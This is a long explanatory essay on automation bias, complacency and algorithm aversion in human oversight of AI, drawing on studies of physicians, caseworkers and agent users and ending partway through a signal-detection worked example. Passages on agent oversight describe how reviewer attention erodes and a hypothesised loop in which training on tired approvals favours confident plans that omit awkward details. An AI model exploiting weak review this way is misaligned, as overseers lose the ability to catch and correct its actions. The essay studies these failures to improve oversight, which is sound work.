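# Overtrust and scepticism in human oversight of AI, from the organisation to the individual

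## Automation bias, complacency and the two levels of trust

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks, approves or overrides what an AI system produces. Employers and regulators rely heavily on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The person checking can fail by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. The organisation can fail too, because it has to decide how much to trust both the system and the person checking it. Researchers began studying these failures in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models, and most of the vocabulary dates from then.

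In one hospital example of this arrangement, patients write to their doctors through an online portal, a language model drafts a reply, and the physician sends, rewrites or ignores the draft. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces one such draft, a 103-word reply about a sore elbow, which ends with a statement that the message "was reviewed and edited by" a named person. The draft includes this statement before anyone has reviewed or edited it, so a hospital that deploys the tool relies on its physicians to do both.

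*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study of 122 physicians in which those with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply and sent longer answers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted an answer to every incoming message, including the 80% that never got a reply. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, but turnaround improved by 6.76%.

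Physicians may have used only 19.4% of the drafts because they read them carefully, not because they distrusted them. The logs cannot show whether the unused drafts were any good, but other evidence suggests many were not. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, in which drafts often missed clinical context. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

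### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does with the output. People's reliance often does not match their trust. A physician may think well of the drafting tool but still type her own reply because opening the draft takes too many clicks, while a colleague who thinks poorly of it may send a draft unread at the end of a long shift.

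Lee and See cite an experiment that gives reason for caution in inferring behaviour from attitudes. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on their general tendency towards complacency with automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. The people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that this is because trusting people adjust their trust better when a system's capability changes.

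Reliance is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right in the case at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, but they add that trust can also be too coarse. A physician might trust the drafting tool to the right degree on average and still go wrong, because she trusts it equally with appointment reminders, where it is reliable, and test results, where it is not. She lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which is trust tied to a particular function or moment.

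Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, even against contrary evidence. Suppose software drafts a message telling a patient that no test results are available. The physician has just seen the results in the chart, but she assumes the software has information she lacks. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely because it has usually worked. In the same example, a complacent physician would not open the chart because the last two hundred drafts were fine.

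Researchers had mostly treated automation bias and complacency as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, much as they do for a physician working through an inbox.

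The resulting errors also come in two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the physician sends the message saying that there are no results. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the software does not mark a message about chest pain as urgent and the message waits until morning. In the classic example of omission, the crew of the cruise liner Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a full day before it ran aground.

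Researchers disagree slightly about what causes each error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts both errors as automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied what people do when automation first fails after a long run of correct performance. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The second usage is more helpful for designing checks, because the two errors need different remedies. A reviewer can check a wrong sentence against the record, but nothing on the screen prompts her to look for a missing one.

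*For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is a strong argument for keeping the reviewer, but the review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to notice what is missing.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, means rejecting algorithmic advice that is at least as good as the alternative. A physician who deletes an accurate draft and spends five minutes writing an equivalent one shows this aversion. So, perhaps, did the paper-mill operators in Lee and See's review who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The definition requires the advice to be at least as good because otherwise every sensible refusal would count as aversion.

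Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". Later work has not found that people consistently tend towards one or the other. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, concludes that the evidence fits neither simple aversion nor simple appreciation, since people underuse beneficial AI and also over-rely on deficient systems. Practical guidance has begun to reflect this. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), the Alan Turing Institute's workbook for civil servants, gives "automation-distrust bias" its own heading alongside overreliance.

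### What an organisation decides and what an individual decides

The discussion so far concerns the person reviewing an output, but the organisation also makes decisions about the AI system. It decides where to deploy the system, how much checking to fund and what to report about the results. An individual reviewer decides whether to act on a particular draft, alert or citation. The organisation usually bases its decisions on averages, while the reviewer relies on the details of the case.

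At the organisational level, Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine does not do, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge had described in 1983 under the name "ironies of automation". Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a reviewer's error may stem from a manager's decision. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point with two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The two services built different doctrine and training around their automation, and so embedded different biases in its use.

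There is little reason to expect the two levels of trust to move together. Research on trust between people, which Lee and See review, has found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific party. Employees' trust in their supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on perceived support and justice. If the same holds for machines, a chief executive's confidence in "our AI" and a nurse's confidence in the alert on her screen have different causes. This is an extrapolation, however, and Lee and See reported that very little research had tested how organisational context affects trust in automation.

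Organisations also have two things to trust, the AI and the people who check it. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default. Many expected to move to looser supervision, and one, speaking of the energy industry, described building up confidence until "we can incrementally release the human". Whether that is prudent depends on the source of the confidence. A long run without incidents could mean that the AI makes few errors, that the reviewers catch them or that nobody has noticed them yet.

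The two kinds of trust can differ widely within one organisation, as a law firm's case shows. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a filing that contained citations an AI system had made up. The firm's official policy placed very little trust in AI. Its lawyers had to complete tracked training before they could use the tools, and that training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to the firm's letter in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported that the firm did not properly review the citations or follow its own protocols, and Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, noted that a secondary review also failed. The firm seems to have overtrusted its own checking. One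 bad filing does not establish an error rate, and the same reviewers may catch most errors. But the case shows why organisational overtrust has to include reliance on either the AI system or its reviewers beyond what their measured performance warrants.

Either level, then, can trust too much or too little, which gives four combinations.

| | Individual trusts too much | Individual trusts too little |
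|---|---|---|
| **Organisation trusts too much** | The UK Post Office and users of its faulty accounting software (not AI) accepted the system's errors against substantial evidence, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution. | A New York health system had AI draft a reply to every patient message, and staff used 19.4% of the drafts. This fits only if many of the unused drafts were sound. |
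| **Organisation trusts too little** | Suppose an employer bans an accurate AI tool, and an employee uses it anyway and pastes in the output unread. | The US Navy's approach to AEGIS leaned towards human judgement, and in one case a bias against the automation caused harm. |

The Post Office and AEGIS examples come from Kahn and colleagues. The AEGIS example fits only loosely, because a doctrine that favours human judgement may be right in general and still fail in a particular case. The employer is imaginary, but the behaviour is plausible. In the survey behind the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 58% of employees used AI intentionally at work, and almost half admitted to using it in risky ways.

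### The hypothesis of aggregate overtrust and case-level scepticism

The upper-right cell represents the hypothesis that organisations overtrust AI in aggregate while the individuals who must act on its outputs doubt them case by case. This is plausible because managers see the business case and reviewers see the mistakes, but that does not establish that it happens. University of Queensland's *A survey of over 17,000 people indicates only half of us* reports that managers are more comfortable with AI at work than other employees and trust it more. However, a survey of general attitudes does not show what anyone does with a particular output.

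Showing that an organisation overtrusts an AI system while its reviewers doubt it would take evidence from both levels of the same organisation, using the same system. The organisation would have to be cutting back on checking, or promising safety, to a degree that the reviewers' detection rate (the share of wrong outputs they catch) does not justify. The reviewers would have to doubt particular outputs when they have to act on them. Whoever has to fix the problem would also need to know whether those doubts are warranted, because the organisation is ignoring what its own staff know if they are, and paying for good advice that its reviewers don't take if they are not.

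The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be reviewers approving wrong outputs. There is some reason to expect this, since *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, identifies automation bias and time pressure as effects that can make clinicians more likely to accept erroneous suggestions. An organisation that is stricter than its staff, or one that relies on AI as much as its measurements justify, would also count against the hypothesis. The approval rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers accept, is weak evidence by itself. Approving 98% of outputs is fine if 2% are wrong and the reviewers rejected those, but if 20% are wrong, the reviewers approved wrong outputs amounting to at least 18% of the total.

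An organisation and its staff can trust the same system to different degrees without either being mistaken. Suppose an alert system screens 10,000 patients, ten of whom have a dangerous condition. It catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest, or about 500 people. The system has classified 95% of patients correctly, so a manager has some reason to be pleased with it. But fewer than one in fifty alarms is for a patient with the condition, so the nurse who answers them is right to be sceptical of any given one. Problems arise if the manager takes the 95% to mean that alarms are usually right, or if the nurse stops answering them. Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms for much of the disuse they describe, and trace these alarms to designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

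A British government pilot seems to show an optimistic organisation with doubtful staff, which resembles the hypothesis but does not test it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool for summarising asylum interview transcripts, which the department tried out between May and December 2024. Caseworkers who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, according to a written answer to Parliament (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). The department judged the results promising, and EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported that the department planned to expand its use of AI. Yet 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

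The error figures come from another ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This was cautious, and the department had not yet put the tool into operational use. But because the caseworkers never saw the summaries the specialists knew to be wrong, the pilot could not show how many they would have caught.

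## Why organisations and individuals come to trust AI differently

If specialists had not removed 9% of the summaries, the Home Office's caseworkers would have had to look for about one bad summary in eleven while also working on the claims. People tend to do this kind of checking badly. Psychologists have tested several explanations for this in individuals, but the explanations for why an organisation and its staff trust AI differently are mostly theoretical.

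### Attention and rare errors

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to competition for attention, and experiments support this link. The same competition can also make complacency last. A physician who compares forty AI drafts with the chart and finds nothing wrong has spent time that other patients needed, so she checks the next forty less closely and misses the errors that would have changed her mind about the drafts. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

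Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI outputs behaved the same way, improving a system from 50% wrong to 1% wrong would cut missed errors from 3.5% of outputs to 0.3%. But the reviewers' detection rate would fall from 93% to 70%, so an organisation that had measured it on the old system would now overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch.

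Psychologists disagree about the cause. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, a person's ability to tell a target from a distractor, from the criterion, the amount of evidence they require before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects tended to come from small studies and from studies that told people after every trial whether they were right, which few workplaces do.

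Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, emphasise attention more. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the target's rarity. This finding relies on people's reports about their own thoughts, but it fits the attention account well.

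Applying these findings to AI review is an inference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, so the same framework applies. However, a physician reading a fluent paragraph of medical advice does not know exactly what she is looking for, unlike a person looking for a T.

### The skill needed to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes people's ability to supervise it. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where operators watch the system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so operators who once ran the plant by hand may handle it like beginners when they have to take over, just when something unusual has gone wrong. They also lack a feel for the state of the process, which manual operators used to acquire by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

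Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot easily judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

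Her paper made its argument without an experiment, but doctors have since tested its claim about skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal rather than proof.

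A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

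The Norwegian study has the stronger design because it was prospective and compared each doctor with herself. But it was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with odds of detection from 24% lower to 12% higher. Deskilling in colonoscopy therefore remains an open question. Both studies measured doctors working alone, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with supervision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments closer to that concern. People who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers were later less able to detect even its obvious errors.

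### How overseeing agents might weaken oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments. They summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent is pursuing her own goal while authorising the agent's steps, which arrive faster than she can review them. She approves one request after another and gradually stops paying attention. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she gets worse at recognising a bad step.

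Their most original claim is that approvals from tired users could influence how the AI is trained. Developers train models partly on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour the kind of plan that tired people approve, with a confident summary, few interruptions and the awkward details left out. Such plans are harder to scrutinise, so the next round of approvals carries even less information. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is not a reliable sign that a plan is correct.

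Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a potential one and do not test it. Its strength would depend on how much weight developers give to approvals. An agent trained mainly on whether its code passed independent tests should be less exposed to it. Approval records from coding agents cannot confirm or rule out the loop, because they show what people accepted but not how those decisions affected later models.

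Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. The distinction is fair, but the Norwegian trial gives the objection some support because it found no lasting harm from one kind of AI assistance.

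The evidence favours Mitchell and colleagues over another objection, that better interfaces will solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which people missed small but consequential errors. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident even though they missed defects because they ran generic checks. These studies show that oversight of agents can be weak, but not that it gets weaker with use, which is the claim that most needs testing.

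### A simple model of checking

So far the explanations have concerned what people are able to notice. Whether they try to notice it also depends on what checking is worth to them. A reviewer has reason to check an output when

**p × L × d > c**

where p is the chance of error as she believes it to be, L is the loss she would bear if an error slipped through, d is the chance that checking finds the error, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss she can expect to avoid by checking.

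Suppose that 4% of a hospital's AI-drafted replies to patients contain a serious error, and that a manager and a physician both know this. Comparing a draft with the chart takes three minutes and reveals 80% of errors. The manager measures staff time saved, and a wrong reply takes 20 minutes to follow up. The physician's name is on the reply, and she would find a complaint about as bad as losing ten hours of work.

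| | Manager | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of error (p) | 4% | 4% |
| Loss borne (L) | 20 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Chance that checking finds the error (d) | 80% | 80% |
| Expected loss avoided (p × L × d) | 0.64 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| Cost of checking (c) | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decision | Do not pay for checking | Check every draft |

The manager and the physician agree completely about the AI but treat it differently. Which of them is right depends on how much harm a wrong reply does to everyone, including the patient. Checking breaks even when the average harm is equivalent to about 94 minutes of lost time, which is 3 ÷ (0.04 × 0.8). If wrong replies sometimes delay urgent treatment, the average harm is probably far greater than that, and the manager is overtrusting the AI. The physician is wasting her time by checking if wrong replies usually lead to one extra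 phone call.

In the example, the manager overtrusts the AI and the physician doubts it because the physician takes the blame for mistakes. If the hospital bore the consequences of every mistake and its physicians only had to meet a daily quota, the same calculation would make the manager cautious and the physicians careless reviewers. The model therefore supports the hypothesis only for organisations that shift the consequences of errors onto their staff.

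Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, develop a fuller theory in which the worker can also do the task herself. Worker and institution gain and lose different amounts from success and failure, so a rational worker with no automation bias may still check less than the institution would like. Her payoff changes in proportion to how much she delegates, so her best choice is normally to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her ability to verify can switch her abruptly from one to the other. An organisation might therefore get little warning before checking collapsed. Improving the AI can also make some workers' results worse, because they then delegate too much.

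The manager and the physician were both right about p, but people often are not. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much time such a mistake wastes. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours. If the AI errs often enough to be worth checking, a worker who believes it is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task, but dealing with the extra errors turns this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who underestimates the AI by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. A manager who counts only the time saved would therefore prefer the overtrusting worker.

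Some evidence suggests that people respond to these factors. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes participants who engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more noticeable. But people may not weigh every factor as the formula does. In the visual search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity affected performance more than reward did. Raising the stakes may therefore not make up for a reviewer's belief that errors are very rare.

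Lijo's own experiment used an AI reviewer. When the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. This supports the logic of the model but is not evidence about people. None of these studies compared a manager with an employee using the same system, so the contrast in the table remains a prediction.

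### How each level affects the other

Managers decide how much output an AI system produces, and reviewers have to check it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents can write more code. Suppose the physician has an hour a day to check drafts, which allows three minutes each for 20 drafts. If the hospital sends her 60, she has one minute for each. On the detection curve that Lijo uses, in which each extra minute finds a constant share of the remaining errors, her detection rate would fall from 80% to about 42%. She would then miss almost nine times as many errors in three times as many drafts. Her approval rate would probably rise, and a manager who took that as a sign of quality might send her even more drafts.

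*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, finds the same warning repeated across the literature, but notes that most independent evaluations of oversight used simulated conditions. There is a little evidence from workplaces. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an eight-month study of a US technology company in which higher productivity from generative AI came with cognitive fatigue and weaker decisions. It also says that Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This puts expertise where it is needed but sends a growing volume of work to a small group. Spatola adds that productivity targets and time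 pressure, which raise c in the model, can make relying on the system the rational choice.

Averages can mislead the people who set these volumes. Suppose the hospital's 4% error rate comes from 1,000 drafts, made up of 900 routine ones with nine errors and 100 about test results with 31. The manager's figure is correct, but a physician who handles test results faces an error rate of 31%. At that rate even the manager's narrow accounting would justify a check, since 0.31 × 20 × 0.8 is almost five minutes. Overall accuracy can also hide how much human work a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's.

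Organisations often respond to doubts about a reviewer by adding another, but sharing the responsibility can mean that nobody checks. Suppose two physicians must both approve each draft. Each expects the other to catch 80% of errors, so each believes that only 0.8% of drafts contain an error the other will miss. Each also expects to share the blame, so L falls to 300 minutes. The expected benefit of checking is then 0.008 × 300 × 0.8, or 1.9 minutes, which is less than the three minutes a check takes. If both reason this way, neither checks and all the errors go through, while the organisation believes it has two safeguards.

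This is a theoretical result, but experiments also suggest that extra people are a weaker safeguard than they appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together for rare targets, which did not improve detection. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's separate judgements generally reduced errors, but did not reduce misses when only 10% of images contained the target. Individuals missed more than half of those targets, so the majority was usually wrong too. Neither result shows that people left the work to each other, because reviewers with a shared blind spot can miss the same targets even when each is trying hard.

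When an error gets through, the organisation has to decide what went wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often lands on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

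Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from another tank that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems in the pipe where the trouble began, yet early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices.

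The checking model suggests that blame makes people careful only if they can find the errors. Suppose the AI draft omits a warning, and the physician's usual check has a 10% chance of revealing that something is missing. The expected benefit of the check is then 0.04 × 600 × 0.1, or 2.4 minutes, which is less than the time the check takes. She has reason to approve the draft without checking it, even though she will be blamed if it harms someone. The manager's L stays at 20 minutes, so the organisation has little reason to revise its trust in the AI. Elish's evidence consists of case histories and press coverage, which show that operators can be blamed in this way, but not how often this happens or whether organisations that blame an operator go on to trust their systems too much.

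## How overtrust and scepticism are measured

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure how often people trust a system too much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier experiments, some of which measured how often people disagreed with an AI, others whether they copied or corrected its text, and others whether they accepted an incorrect prediction. The same person can look trusting on one measure and sceptical on another.

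### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires measure attitudes by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". They are the most common measure of trust in medical research. Of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust. Forty-one of those used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only six checked whether trust matched the AI's accuracy. The methods varied too much for the review to determine how far stated trust differs from actual reliance, or in which direction.

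People also report their own reliance inaccurately. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance attributed to an AI or to other people, and half of the guidance was wrong. Participants who said they had always used the guidance matched it on an average of only 49.7 of the 80 faces, while those who said they had not used it matched it on 43.5. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found a correlation of 0.355 between students' overreliance and their recognition of it, so their self-reports accounted for only about 13% of the variation in overreliance.

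Attitudes may also be a poor guide to the quality of the work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent for a data-analysis task. Their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better. With only 20 participants, these findings are tentative and need following up.

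Questionnaires predict some behaviour. In the face experiment, people with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse at the task with AI guidance, but not with human guidance. However, a change in attitude is weak evidence of a change in reliance. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed warnings about a flattering AI changed how users rated it but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

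A questionnaire also has to specify what people are trusting. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared assistants that argued for true claims with assistants that argued for false ones. Participants who received no feedback were harder to persuade of the false claims, yet in a final trial they trusted both kinds of assistant equally. They doubted particular outputs without concluding that the system was unreliable. An employer that surveys staff about "the AI" could therefore record high trust among people who reject many of its outputs.

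### Switching, accepting and rejecting

In many experiments, a person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and may then change the answer. Researchers measure how often people switch. This switching rate is the main outcome in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with West Point cadets. The first answer shows what the person would have done alone, so a switch is good evidence that the advice had an effect. But the switching rate combines changes for the better with changes for the worse.

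*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured overtrust and scepticism separately in ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The 80% is less reassuring given that people also rejected 66% of the advice that would have corrected them.

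How often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice are therefore more informative than switching alone, but both measures depend on which cases researchers count. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials analysed, while their predicted rate was 8.3% in trials where the advice was wrong. If most of the advice in an experiment is good, the rate across all trials will be low even if participants are gullible.

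The 80% also leaves out cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases. Its wrong answer contradicted the person's first answer in 13% of cases, and in the other 10% the person had already made the same mistake. If that 10% is included, people avoided only about 45% of the AI's errors (0.80 × 13 ÷ 23).

Someone who rejects correct AI advice may distrust AI or may be confident in her own answer. Comparing how people respond to identical advice attributed to an AI or to humans helps distinguish these explanations. Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sources. Participants matched the guidance on 48.4 faces when it supposedly came from an AI and 46.9 when it supposedly came from people.

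Accepting correct advice does not guarantee a correct answer. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used an AI for quiz questions. Students followed correct guidance but still answered incorrectly in 66 conversations, and followed it and answered correctly in 65. Measuring only acceptance would not distinguish these two groups.

### Approval rates and time spent checking

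Unlike experimenters, employers usually do not know which outputs are wrong, so they often rely instead on approval and override rates from their logs of reviewers' decisions.

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, such as deleting a file or making a payment, and ten of them are harmful. One group of reviewers catches 90% of the harmful actions, and another catches 13.6%, the rate among paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If both groups approve everything else, their approval rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though the first group approves one harmful action and the second approves about nine.

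If each group rejects 300 actions (3% of the total) and its detection rate stays the same, both groups have the same approval rate.

| Reviewers | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions passed | Good actions rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90%, reject nothing else | 9 | 1 | 0 | 99.91% |
| Catch 13.6%, reject nothing else | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Catch 90%, reject 3% overall | 9 | 1 | 291 | 97% |
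| Catch 13.6%, reject 3% overall | 1.4 | 8.6 | 299 | 97% |

The reviewers in the last row reject 33 times as many actions as those in the first, but nearly all of their rejections are mistakes, and they miss most of the harmful actions. A manager might wrongly take the high number of rejections as a sign of vigilance.

An approval may not reflect a judgement about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 31 of them involved approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Overrides are also hard to interpret, as a physician may rewrite an accurate draft because she dislikes its tone.

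Some organisations might measure how long reviewers spend checking. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. People who received an AI's recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who received tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, took 48.5 seconds. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

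Checking time is more useful for ruling out a proper review than for confirming one. A reviewer who approves a 40-page report in four seconds cannot have read it. If the report stays open for an hour, the reviewer may have read it closely, but may also have checked the wrong things or been doing something else.

### Separating detection from suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors either by getting better at recognising them or by rejecting more outputs, including correct ones. Signal detection theory separates the two, as in the visual search studies. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating the reviewer's task as detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs.

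The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is. Bad outputs tend to seem more wrong than good ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The reviewer rejects any output whose apparent wrongness exceeds her threshold. Let H be the detection rate, and F the share of good outputs she rejects. Her ability to tell good from bad is

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

and her threshold is

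**c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that she rejects good and bad outputs equally often. A positive c means that she is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means that she is ready to. (This c is a threshold, unlike the cost of checking in the earlier model.)

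The two groups that reject 3% of actions now look very different:

- For the reviewers who catch 90%, z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −1.89, so d′ is about 3.2 and c is 0.3.
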